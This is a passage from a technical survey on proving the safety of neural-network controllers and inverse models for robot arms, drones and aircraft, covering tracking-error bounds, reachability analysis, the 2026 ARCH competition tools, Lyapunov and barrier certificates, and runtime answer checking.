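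If the inverse model is exact, the arm accelerates exactly as commanded, so

ë + 20ė + 100e = 0.

An initial error of 1° then shrinks to 0.04° in half a second. If the network's torque is wrong by ε, the acceleration is wrong by ε divided by the inertia. For the one-joint arm, with an inertia of 1 kg·m², the equation becomes

ë + 20ė + 100e = ε.

With zero initial error, its solution adds up the effects of all past torque errors:

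e(t) = ∫ s·e^(−10s)·ε(t − s) ds, for s from 0 to t.

The factor s·e^(−10s), where e ≈ 2.718, describes how the angle error caused by a brief torque error grows and then decays. The area under it is 1/100, so if |ε| never exceeds 0.5 N·m, the angle error never exceeds 0.005 rad, or 0.29°. The corresponding factor for velocity is (1 − 10s)·e^(−10s). The area under its absolute value is 0.0736, so under the same limit on ε, the velocity error never exceeds 0.037 rad/s.

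Tightening either bound requires more information about ε. A constant error of 0.5 N·m pushes the angle error towards 0.005 rad. If the torque error then flips to −0.5 N·m, the velocity error briefly reaches 0.037 rad/s.

### Keep the arm inside the verified domain

The calculation assumes that the torque error stays below 0.5 N·m, but the proof guarantees this only inside the verified domain. For the one-joint arm, this domain covered angles within ±90°, velocities within ±2 rad/s and accelerations within ±5 rad/s². The tracking error could take the arm outside it, where the network's torque might be wrong by any amount.

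The domain therefore has to be wider than the planned motion. The angle needs a margin of 0.29° and the velocity a margin of 0.037 rad/s. Acceleration needs much more, because the network receives the commanded acceleration, which includes the feedback. The feedback can change it by up to

100 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.0368 = 1.24 rad/s².

The plan must therefore stay within ±89.7°, ±1.96 rad/s and ±3.76 rad/s². These limits are slightly cautious because the largest angle and velocity errors cannot push the feedback in the same direction at once. Applying the integral to the whole feedback term reduces the margin to 0.64 rad/s².

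With these margins, the arm never leaves the domain. If it did, there would be a first moment T at which the angle or velocity error reached its limit. Until T, every input to the network would be in the verified domain, so the torque error would be at most 0.5 N·m and the integrals would apply. But over a finite time the areas are strictly smaller than 1/100 and 0.0736, so both errors would still be below their limits at T, which is a contradiction.

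The initial error must also be small for the argument to hold. If the arm starts 0.02 rad (1.1°) from the plan, the feedback immediately changes the commanded acceleration by 2 rad/s², and the engineer must add that change to the margin.

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) applies similar reasoning to learned forward models. It turns a slope-based error bound, like those in the previous section, into a tracking bound that holds inside a trusted domain. A planner then chooses only paths along which the arm or vehicle provably stays in that domain.

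### Several joints

With several joints, ε is a vector of torque errors, and the inverse of the inertia matrix M converts it into acceleration errors:

ë + 20ė + 100e = M⁻¹ε.

For the two-link arm with its 1 kg masses, M⁻¹ can turn a torque error of total size 0.5 N·m into an acceleration error of 2.9 rad/s², as before. The combined angle error can then reach 0.029 rad (1.7°), almost six times the one-joint arm's error. Even with the sharper integral, the commanded acceleration needs a margin of 3.7 rad/s². If the proof covers accelerations up to 5 rad/s², only 1.3 rad/s² remains for the planned motion.

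A more accurate network would reduce this margin. Having the verifier bound M⁻¹ε instead of ε may also help, because the network's largest torque errors may not lie in the direction that M⁻¹ stretches most.

If the engineer knows a limit on the acceleration error, the controller can also use that limit directly. In *Provably Robust Learning-Based Approach for High-Accuracy Tracking Control of Lagrangian Systems*, Helwa, Heins and Schoellig (2018) add a command that opposes the deviation and is as large as the limit. They prove that the tracking error then settles into a region that the engineer can make as small as desired.

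The extra command also changes the input of the inverse model, which can increase the error the command is meant to overcome. To prevent this feedback from growing without limit, Helwa and colleagues require the estimated inertia matrix M̂ to be close enough to the true matrix M that ‖M⁻¹(M̂ − M)‖ < 1. They suggest that an engineer can always achieve this by setting M̂ to the average of the smallest and largest inertia, times the identity matrix. This fails for the two-link arm, whose inertia ranges from 0.17 to 5.83, because the average is 3 and the norm reaches 16.5. Using the harmonic mean, 0.33, instead gives a norm of 0.94, which meets the condition.

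They compute their limit from a Gaussian process, with the formula from the previous section. In simulations of a two-joint arm whose assumed masses were 30% wrong, the average root-mean-square (RMS) error fell from 0.377 rad with the plain controller to 0.014 rad. On a six-joint industrial arm with artificial disturbances, it fell from 0.111 to 0.068 rad. In both tests they replaced the theorem's confidence factor with three standard deviations, so the theorem's probability guarantee does not apply to these results.

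### Motor limits

The motor's torque limit has to cover the planned torque, the feedback torque and the network's error. When the one-joint arm is horizontal and rising at 2 rad/s, a motor with a 12 N·m limit uses 9.81 N·m to counter gravity and 0.2 N·m to counter friction. Reserving 0.5 N·m for the network's error and 1.24 N·m for feedback leaves 0.25 N·m, so the planned upward acceleration can be at most 0.25 rad/s².

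If the plan requires 5 rad/s² instead, the motor falls 3.01 N·m short. After 0.2 seconds the angle error is about 0.06 rad, 12 times the bound. The feedback controller then commands even more torque, which the motor can't deliver.

Helwa and colleagues leave motor limits out of their analysis. *Guaranteed Trajectory Tracking under Learned Dynamics with Contraction Metrics and Disturbance Estimation* (2021) uses the learned model's error to derive a bound on the feedback effort. An engineer can subtract that bound from the motor's capacity before planning the motion.

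For robots with fewer motors than degrees of freedom, *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning* maps the desired forces to the closest ones the motors can produce. The difference acts as another torque error, which the tracking bound has to include.

### Delays and noisy sensors

The error equation assumes that the controller updates the torque continuously. A real controller holds each torque until the next update while the arm keeps moving. At 2 rad/s, the gravity torque can change by 0.02 N·m between updates if they are 1 ms apart, which is harmless. If they are 20 ms apart, it can change by 0.39 N·m, almost as much as the network's error limit.

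Slow updates can also make the feedback unstable, even with a perfect inverse model. If the arm's acceleration stays constant between updates, gains of 100 and 20 bring the arm to rest only when the updates are less than 0.1 seconds apart.

Sensor noise affects the torque through the feedback. Suppose an encoder measures the angle in steps of 0.0001 rad and the controller estimates velocity from readings one millisecond apart. The estimate can be wrong by 0.1 rad/s. With a velocity gain of 20, that error changes the commanded acceleration by 2 rad/s². For an inertia of 1 kg·m², the torque then changes by 2 N·m, four times the network's error. Filtering the velocity reduces the noise but adds delay.

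Higher gains reduce the effect of the network's error but make the other two problems worse. The first two columns of results in the table assume a torque error of at most 0.5 N·m, with no delay or noise:

| Gains | Largest angle error | Largest velocity error | Longest time between updates | Torque change from encoder steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 10 | 0.02 rad | 0.074 rad/s | 0.2 s | 1 N·m |
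| 100 and 20 | 0.005 rad | 0.037 rad/s | 0.1 s | 2 N·m |
| 400 and 40 | 0.00125 rad | 0.018 rad/s | 0.05 s | 4 N·m |
| 10,000 and 200 | 0.00005 rad | 0.004 rad/s | 0.01 s | 20.5 N·m |

A 12 N·m motor cannot achieve the last row. Higher gains also don't reduce the acceleration margin. It is 1.24 rad/s² in every row because the feedback has to cancel the same torque error.

*Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) describes the same trade-off and concludes that precise tracking needs an accurate model. In *Stable Model-based Control with Gaussian Process Regression for Robot Manipulators*, Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018) also use a better model to allow lower gains. Their tracking bound holds only with a stated probability.

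### Flexible joints

Most industrial arms drive their joints through gears, which bend, stick and have play, so part of the motor's torque twists the drive before it moves the link. Minis and Uebel show that the error equation then contains terms that neither feedback gain can compensate for, even if the model of the rigid arm is perfect. They report that computed-torque control had worked best on research arms whose motors drive the joints directly.

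To address this on a seven-joint geared arm, they added a fast control loop at each joint that measures and corrects the torque. All three versions they tried tracked better than conventional feedback. Such a loop makes the rigid-arm equation a more reasonable plant model for verifying a network, but the bound must still include the remaining torque error. Without such a loop, the engineer has to include the drive's flexibility in the forward model and verify a larger inverse.

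### An inverse model in front of a stable controller

Many commercial robots accept only position or velocity commands for a built-in controller, not torque commands. An inverse model can still help by adjusting those commands, but it then inverts the robot together with its controller, not just the mechanics. *Deep Neural Networks for Improved, Impromptu Trajectory Tracking of Quadrotors* (2016) introduced this design for drones. The design reduced the average tracking error by 43% on 30 trajectories that were not in the training data.

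Zhou, Helwa and Schoellig (2017), in *Design of Deep Neural Networks as Add-on Blocks*, worked out which function the network has to learn. In a linear system, a change in the command first affects the output after some number of steps r, which an engineer can read off a simple step test. The output at that time is

y(t + r) = (a term that depends on the current state) + b·u(t),

where u is the command and b is a constant. The network therefore needs the current state and the wanted output r steps ahead, and it has to solve this equation for u.

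A proved bound on the network's error would also bound the tracking error. If the network's command is wrong by at most δ, the output r steps later is wrong by at most |b|·δ, and the errors do not accumulate in the output. The state must still stay in the verified domain, which requires a stable inverse. Zhou and colleagues state that requirement but do not bound δ.

They attribute stability to the built-in controller and only the improvement in tracking to the network. This separation is clear if the network receives only the planned trajectory. If it also receives the measured state, it forms a second feedback loop around the controller. Limiting the network's output then keeps a stable linear system's motion bounded, but the system may still oscillate or track badly.

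### Proofs that assume the error bound

Most stability proofs for learned controllers begin with a limit on the model's error and leave open where it comes from. The drone-landing controller of Shi and colleagues is an example. They prove that the position error eventually shrinks to at most

ε / (λ·(k − L·ρ)),

where ε is the assumed limit on the force error, λ and k are feedback gains, L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ρ limits how much the command changes between steps. With a mass of 1 kg, both gains at 10 and L·ρ = 0, this is the same calculation as for the one-joint arm: a force error of 0.5 N gives a position error of 0.005 m. The term L·ρ appears because the network predicts the force from the previous command. If it equals 2, the limit rises to 0.00625 m.

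In this formula, L comes from the network itself, because spectral normalization guarantees it by construction, but ε does not. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) similarly derives only part of what is needed from the network. It makes a drone with unknown dynamics imitate a simple reference model, and limiting the network's Lipschitz constant guarantees that the adaptive system is stable. In experiments, the drone balanced an inverted pendulum in flight, but the paper leaves the effect of the remaining adaptation error on the pendulum's controller to future work.

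### Proofs that analyse the network

*Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations* (Cheng, Hu and Liu, 2024) calculates bounds from the network's weights. The network is a forward model, and each command has a bounded error. An inaccurate inverse model affects a plant in the same way. Linear bound propagation gives a set that contains every possible next state. The controller then chooses a command for which this whole set satisfies the constraints.

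On a simulated pendulum with command errors of up to 1.0, the average tracking error was 0.58, compared with 1.58 for a standard robust method that linearizes the model. With errors of up to 0.01, the two methods performed almost equally. In a simulation of a simple car, the set of possible states grew exponentially without feedback but stayed bounded with it.

The guarantee does not cover any difference between the network and a real pendulum or car, because Cheng and colleagues treat the trained network as the true plant. The method is also slow. For the car, it took 2.8 seconds on average to choose a command meant to last only 0.1 seconds.

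*System-level Safety Guard* (2023) handles the first problem by allowing for a bounded difference between the network and the plant. It encodes the network in a mixed-integer program and looks for a command that keeps the next state safe despite this difference and actuator errors. It analyzes the network exactly but assumes the bound on the difference.

When the plant's equations are known, one proof can cover both the network and the tracking behaviour. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a controller under which any two motions of the system approach each other exponentially. If one of them is the planned motion, the actual motion converges to it. The paper uses bound propagation to reduce the proof for a box of states to checks at the corners of a set of matrices. A quadrotor with ten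 state variables requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks, which a GPU can run in parallel. Training the controller and verifying a ten-dimensional region took less than ten minutes, not counting compilation.

This approach avoids a separate torque bound, but it ties the proof to one controller. A proved bound for an inverse model is easier to reuse. If the engineer changes the gains, they only have to repeat the short calculation for the tracking error and the margins, provided the new motion still fits in the verified domain.

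### Neural networks in flight control

Aircraft engineers use the same principle, which they call dynamic inversion. The controller uses an approximate model of the aircraft to calculate the control-surface movements that should produce the desired rotation, and feedback corrects the remaining error. A damaged wing or jammed control surface makes the model wrong, so researchers added neural networks that learn a correction during flight.

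NASA tested this on a modified F-15 fighter. An earlier version of the system used a network to update estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* describes the second generation, which instead adapts the network to reduce any difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model, whatever its cause. During flights in 2006, engineers simulated failures through the control system while the network was learning. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports later improvements to the adaptation.

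Control theorists have proved stability for many adaptive networks of this general kind. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) summarizes several designs whose tracking errors provably shrink to a small region around zero. One design assumes that the unknown dynamics are sufficiently smooth and updates the weights by a rule chosen to keep the whole system stable.

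A verifier's torque bound applies only to the weights the verifier analysed, and a network that learns in flight soon has different ones. NASA ran the learning software on a separate research processor, while the flight-critical processor limited the software's commands and monitored the aircraft, so NASA did not rely on the network being correct.

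## Verify the closed loop directly

The tracking guarantee in the previous section assumes a limit on the network's torque error, which can only be measured against a correct torque. Some tasks have no single correct command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that steers a small spacecraft to dock with another. The network learned by trial and error, and at most moments many different thrusts would work. The requirement is on the spacecraft's speed, which must stay below a limit that tightens as it approaches the other craft. To prove that it does, the engineer has to treat the network and the plant as one system.

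Direct analysis can also help when a correct torque exists. With an error bound, the engineer must treat every error as equally harmful and assume it could take its worst value at every moment. If the one-joint arm is approaching a mechanical stop, a network that brakes 3 N·m too hard violates a 0.5 N·m error limit but makes a collision less likely. The engineer could still prove by direct analysis that the arm never hits the stop.

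### Following every possible motion

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, from a given set of starting states. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so programs compute a larger set that contains it, called an enclosure. Each control step repeats the same work:

1. Enclose the current states, for example in a box.
2. Bound the network's output over that enclosure, usually by linear bound propagation.
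3. Advance the plant's equations to the next update, for every state in the enclosure and every command within the bounds, and enclose the result.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe states, no motion from the starting set reaches them. If the final enclosure lies inside the goal, every motion reaches the goal. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive.

A simulated run that breaks the requirement shows that the closed loop does not always meet it. An ordinary simulation can be slightly wrong, so the tools CORA and JuliaReach then recompute that run with guaranteed error bounds.

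### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a network cancels gravity and friction on the one-joint arm and adds an acceleration of −2·velocity to slow it down. It updates every 0.1 seconds, and the acceleration stays constant in between. After one step the velocity is

velocity + 0.1·(−2·velocity) = 0.8·velocity.

If the velocity starts between −1 and 1 rad/s, it lies within ±0.8 rad/s after one step and within ±0.11 rad/s after ten. A program that stores only a separate range for each quantity adds a velocity of up to 1 rad/s to a change of up to 0.2 rad/s and gets ±1.2 rad/s. After ten steps its range is ±6.2 rad/s, although the arm has almost stopped. The range grows because the program doesn't record that the network brakes hardest when the arm moves fastest. Linear bounds avoid this problem, as they did in the x² example.

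Boxes also lose the relationship between state variables. For example, the position and velocity of a frictionless mass on a spring trace a circle in suitable units. Suppose the starting states fill a square, with both variables between −1 and 1. After an eighth of an oscillation, the square has turned by 45°, and the smallest upright box around it reaches ±1.41. If the program continues from that box, the box after another eighth reaches ±2. After one full oscillation the box reaches ±16, even though the true states fill the original square again. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

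### Keeping the dependencies between steps

A program can avoid most of this growth by writing the bounds at every step as linear functions of the starting state. For the spring, those functions are exact, so the enclosure after a full oscillation is the original square. Akinwande and colleagues call this symbolic reachability and call the box-by-box procedure concrete reachability.

With a nonlinear plant, the symbolic method still needs a range for every sine and product before it can bound them with straight lines. Akinwande and colleagues get these ranges from a box-by-box pass. If the boxes have already grown wide, the lines are loose, which loosens the symbolic bounds too. Their program, CLIPPER, uses boxes by default and computes symbolic bounds only for the steps where the check fails.

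Other tools use enclosures whose shape preserves the dependencies. A Taylor model, for example, is a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. It can also cover the motion between updates, when an arm could hit something even if its position is safe at each update.

Shen and Chou describe how a program finds a valid interval. Suppose a velocity starts at 1 rad/s and decreases at a rate equal to its current value, and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. The polynomial 1 − t is a rough solution. The program starts with a trial interval of −0.001 to 0.006 for the true velocity minus this polynomial. It then integrates the differential equation using that interval, which gives a difference between −0.0006 and 0.0051. This result lies inside the trial interval, which proves that the trial interval is valid for the whole step. Otherwise the program would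 widen the trial interval and try again. The actual difference at the end of the step is 0.0048.

High-order polynomials are accurate, but their number of terms rises steeply with the number of state variables. Shen and Chou keep only linear or nearly linear polynomials, so storage grows with the square of the number of variables and a GPU can process many sets at once. Their planner uses the reachable sets online and favors movements that keep them small. They report experiments with up to 72 dimensions.

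When the enclosures are still too large, the program can split the starting set and follow each piece separately. CLIPPER can also split an enclosure in the middle of the motion and continue from each part. Akinwande and colleagues compared the two methods on a model car with four state variables and a rotating body with six, allowing each method 96 pieces. Splitting during the motion took 15% to 25% longer than splitting the starting set, but made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

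### The 2026 ARCH competition

Sasaki and colleagues report on a comparison of tools for closed loops with neural networks, which the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds each year. The 2026 comparison covered four tools and twelve benchmarks. The table gives times in seconds for successful proofs on some of the benchmarks. The last column comes from separate tests by Akinwande and colleagues, who used another computer and discrete-time versions of the plants.

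| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | CLIPPER, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Model car (unicycle) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 79 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | No proof | 865 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 106 |
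| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | No proof | No result reported | No proof | No proof |

The quadrotor must reach a target altitude within five seconds and stay there. Its three position and three velocity variables can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach divided this starting set into 1,024 boxes, which explains its long running time. JuliaReach succeeded only when each range was narrowed to ±0.004, which reduced the volume of the starting set to a trillionth of the original.

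However, the number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The docking problem has only four, and its dynamics are linear. Simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys this limit for half the range of starting velocities.

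The two networks for the navigation task have the same structure, but the robust one learned from sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster, which agrees with the earlier results on training for verifiability.

Finding violations is often quick. Three of the tools showed within seven seconds that a controller for a 12-state aircraft model breaks its requirement.

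Two tools can also give opposite results that are both correct, because they model the timing of the network's updates differently. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds controls a pendulum correctly. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates continuously, in which case the pendulum fails to reach the safe range in time.

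A benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance comes closest to a property that no error bound could express. Networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed safe in both cases. At 22.5 it was safe only in the first, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it was unsafe in both. The benchmark requires safety under every sequence of pilot choices, so proving these two cases safe does not prove the full requirement, but a violation in either case is enough to show that the requirement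 fails.

All the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The organizers reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### CLIPPER and the discrete-time quadrotor

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve instances from the 2025 competition, after replacing the differential equations with step-by-step approximations. CLIPPER handled ten, certifying six of the eight whose requirements hold and computing reachable sets for the four whose requirements fail. CORA handled eight and immrax seven.

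The improvement was largest over two older tools that encode the plant and the network in mixed-integer programs. On the model car, they took 66 minutes and four and a half hours, compared with 79 seconds for CLIPPER. They supported only four of the twelve instances, and in seven of the other eight, the network uses a smooth activation function.

CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and navigation tasks. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the set of possible states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports each set as an upright box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect, whereas CORA uses shapes that can rotate.

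All four tools that could accept the 12-state quadrotor in discrete time failed to verify it, including CORA, which had proved the continuous version in 33 seconds. The quadrotor may still be provable despite these failures. The discrete model is a different system and may behave differently under the same controller. Three of the tools were also built mainly for continuous time. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify CROWN-Reach, which then failed on the cruise-control problem that it solves in three seconds in the competition, though they did check each tool's settings against those its developers use. Because the discrete and continuous models differ, a later section discusses what a discrete-time proof establishes about a real machine.

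In these tests, CLIPPER always split states, never neurons. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the car's controller could switch on or off within the enclosures of the first pass. For networks of this size, most of the looseness in the enclosures comes from the plant's equations.

Networks that process images are harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues discuss an emergency-braking system with only two state variables, distance and speed, but its network takes a camera image as input. An earlier method joined up to three control steps into one large network and left 38.7% of the state space undecided. Some of those states need no analysis of the network, because the car would stop in time even with the brakes off.

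### Working backwards

An analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to find the earlier states that lead to them. Suppose the one-joint arm always brakes at 20 rad/s² when it is near a stop. At speed v it needs v²/40 radians to halt, so any state with less room than that leads to a collision. A forward analysis can end once it shows that the arm has more room than that, without following the arm until it halts.

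*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. To prove that a system avoids unsafe states, its algorithm computes a set containing every state that could lead to an unsafe one within the last few steps, and checks that the forward enclosure does not overlap it. This backward set may also include some states that could not. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the algorithm computes a set of states that are all certain to reach it, and checks that the forward enclosure fits inside that set. The set may omit some states that would reach the goal.

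On the model car with a 1,000-neuron controller, the forward method alone took 2,928 seconds to check both kinds of property. FABRIC, using 47 forward steps and three backward steps, took 794 seconds, of which 385 were for the goal and 409 for the unsafe states. FABRIC was slower overall on the six-variable attitude problem, where it took about four hours with the largest network, compared with two for the forward method. On an easy four-variable problem, the backward analysis took far more time than it saved.

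CLIPPER has since become much faster than either version. It took 3.5 seconds for 30 steps of the attitude problem, while FABRIC's tests covered only ten. The controllers were different and CLIPPER used a GPU, so the times are not strictly comparable, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

### Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps from one set of starting states. A certificate removes the time limit by replacing the question about whole trajectories with a condition on individual states.

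A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the point of rest and positive everywhere else. If V decreases along every path the system can take, the system approaches rest, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. For the arm whose velocity is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, V = velocity² works because each step multiplies V by 0.64.

The verifier does not have to follow any motion. It treats the plant, the network and V as a single function and checks, for every state x in a box, that

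V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a chosen number between 0 and 1. V can itself be a neural network. The rule then applies again at the next state, and so on forever. It also limits how long the system takes: with κ = 0.1, V falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps.

A motion might still leave the box, and the verifier has checked nothing outside it. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to the states in the box where V is below some level ρ. For each of these states, the verifier also checks that the next state is still in the box. Since V falls at each step, the next state is also below ρ, so no motion that starts in this region can leave it.

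In continuous time, the condition applies to the rate at which V changes, so the verifier has to bound the gradient of V as well. It must also show that the motion does not point outwards at the edges of the box.

### Why the point of rest needs separate treatment

The decrease in V shrinks to zero at the point of rest. For the arm it is 0.36·velocity², which is less than a millionth at 0.001 rad/s. The verifier's bounds are never perfectly tight, so near rest their error can exceed the decrease the verifier has to prove. Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't help, because one of them always contains the point of rest.

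The network may also be slightly wrong there. Suppose its errors can change the arm's velocity by up to 0.01 rad/s per step. At speeds below 0.05 rad/s, these errors can outweigh the braking, so V may rise and the arm may never stop completely.

For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the point of rest. They choose two levels, c₁ and c₂, and prove that V falls at a sufficient rate wherever it lies between them. If the motion also cannot cross the edges of the box, then whenever V starts below c₂, it eventually falls below c₁ and stays there, because it cannot rise between the two levels.

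In discrete time, a motion could leave the small region in one step, so the engineer has to check separately that it stays inside. For the arm, a speed of at most 0.05 rad/s becomes at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05 rad/s, so the arm stays slow. This proves that the arm ends up nearly at rest. To prove that it stops completely, the engineer needs a network that is exact at rest and a separate analysis of the motion near rest, for example with a linear approximation.

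The same argument covers disturbances. If V would fall by at least 10% per step without a disturbance, and a disturbance can add at most 0.02, then any motion that starts with V at or below 0.2 keeps it there, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. The disturbance can be the error of an inverse model, so an engineer who has a proved bound on that error can use it in a certificate instead of analysing the network again.

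The stability proofs for planar drones mentioned earlier are of this kind. A planar drone has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each.

### Barrier functions

Avoiding a collision does not require the system to settle anywhere. A barrier function h is negative at every unsafe state, and the region where h is zero or more is the one the system must never leave. The condition is that, throughout this region,

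rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the region h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all.

For the arm near its stop, the braking distance gives a barrier function:

h = distance to the stop − v²/40.

In an earlier example the arm moved at 2 rad/s with 0.05 rad to spare, so h was −0.05 and a collision was unavoidable. If the arm brakes at b rad/s², h changes at a rate of v·(b/20 − 1). With α = 10, the condition becomes

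b ≥ 20 − 200·h/v.

At 2 rad/s, the network may let the arm coast when the stop is 0.3 rad away. It must brake the arm at 10 rad/s² or more at 0.2 rad, and at 20 rad/s² or more at 0.1 rad. The verifier checks the braking requirement for every distance and speed in the region, and a network that brakes harder than necessary passes.

Vertovec and colleagues verify a related condition, which requires only that some permitted command satisfies the inequality. This proves that a safe command exists in every state, but a given network may not choose it. The engineer can put the network's own command into the condition, as above, or add a filter that replaces unsafe commands while the system runs.

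The proofs by Vertovec and colleagues described earlier ran on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory. Their program divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, because splitting boxes along the axes works less well when the condition couples several variables.

A suitable V or h must be found before a verifier can check it, and no general method exists for finding one. Engineers often train the certificate and the controller together. A failed check may mean only that the certificate was a bad choice, since the controller might satisfy a different one.

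### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with a controller's discrete decisions. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (NeurIPS 2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start with a rule for which commands are allowed in each state, and a proof in this logic that any controller obeying the rule keeps the system safe forever. A network verifier then only has to check that the network obeys the rule, without analysing the differential equations.

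For the arm, suppose the network chooses an acceleration every 0.01 seconds and can accelerate towards the stop at up to 5 rad/s². At 2 rad/s, one more period of full acceleration moves the arm 0.0203 rad and raises its speed to 2.05 rad/s. Braking at 20 rad/s², it then needs 0.1051 rad to halt. The rule therefore allows acceleration only if the stop is at least 0.1254 rad away, and otherwise requires braking at 20 rad/s² or more. If the arm has room to halt at one update, it still has room at the next, so it never hits the stop. Unlike the barrier condition above, this argument accounts for the time between updates.

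The general form of the rule contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer's program, Mosaic, splits a nonlinear query into linear ones for an ordinary verifier, and applies exact reasoning to the regions where a counterexample remains possible. They used it to prove aircraft collision-avoidance networks safe without a time limit in some scenarios, and to map the regions of counterexamples in others.

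The engineer proves the rule once and, after retraining, repeats only the check on the network. But a network can break the rule and still be safe, for example if it starts braking one update late and then brakes harder than 20 rad/s².

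## Check each answer while the system runs

If a network is too large to verify, the program can check each answer before using it. Inverse problems suit this approach because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. The program runs the answer through the forward model and compares the result with the target.

The Gough platform is an extreme case. It is a plate on six legs, and motors adjust the length of each leg. Given the plate's pose (its position and orientation), one short formula gives the length of each leg. Finding the pose from the leg lengths is much harder. Merlet (2009) explains in *Interval analysis for Certified Numerical Solution of Problems in Robotics* that up to 40 poses can fit the same six lengths.

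### How far a checked answer can be from the truth

For y = 1.5625, the one-ReLU network for y = x² returns 1.225, whose square is 1.5006 and misses y by 0.0619. The slope of x² is at least 2 between 1 and 2, so the answer is within 0.0619/2 = 0.031 of the true cause. The actual error is 0.025.

This bound does not depend on what produced the 1.225, whether a network with a billion parameters or a guess. It requires only that the answer and the true cause both lie between 1 and 2.

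The miss also shows how to improve the answer. Newton's method divides it by the slope at 1.225, which is 2.45, and adds the result to the answer:

1.225 + 0.0619/2.45 = 1.2503.

The error is now about 0.0003, and a second check proves that it is at most 0.00032.

Sensor noise limits this improvement. If the reading of y can be wrong by up to 0.05, the square of the first answer may miss the true value by up to 0.0619 + 0.05, and the bound rises to 0.056. Newton steps can remove only the 0.0619, so the bound never falls below 0.025.

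For a robot arm, the miss is usually the error that matters, so the program can compare it directly with the tolerance. For measurement, the network must return enough of the state for the program to run the forward model. The fuel-gauge network returns only the fuel mass, so a checkable version would also have to estimate roll, pitch and air pressure. The program must also confirm that the answer lies in a region where the inverse is unique. Otherwise it could accept a wrong state that fits the readings equally well, like the mirror image in the beacon room.

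The approach is least useful for torques. An engineer who trusts the textbook equation can calculate the correct torque with no more computation than it takes to check the network's. If the network is used because the equation leaves out friction, the engineer may have no trusted forward model to check it against.

### Prove that an exact solution is nearby

With several variables, a minimum slope over the whole domain can be hard to find, and a small miss alone does not show that an exact solution exists. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem can prove existence from calculations near the answer. Write the problem as F(x) = 0, where F is the forward model minus the target, with n equations and n unknowns. In the version that Merlet uses, the program calculates three numbers at the network's answer x₀:

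- A is the size of the inverse of the Jacobian, measured by the largest row sum of absolute values.
- B is the largest component of the Newton step from x₀.
- C limits the second derivatives within 2B of x₀. For each equation and each variable, it bounds the sum of the absolute second derivatives that involve that variable.

If 2nABC ≤ 1, exactly one solution lies within 2B of x₀, and Newton's method converges to it from x₀.

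In the x² example, A = 1/2.45 = 0.408, B = 0.0253 and C = 2, so 2ABC = 0.041. The theorem guarantees exactly one solution within 0.051 of 1.225.

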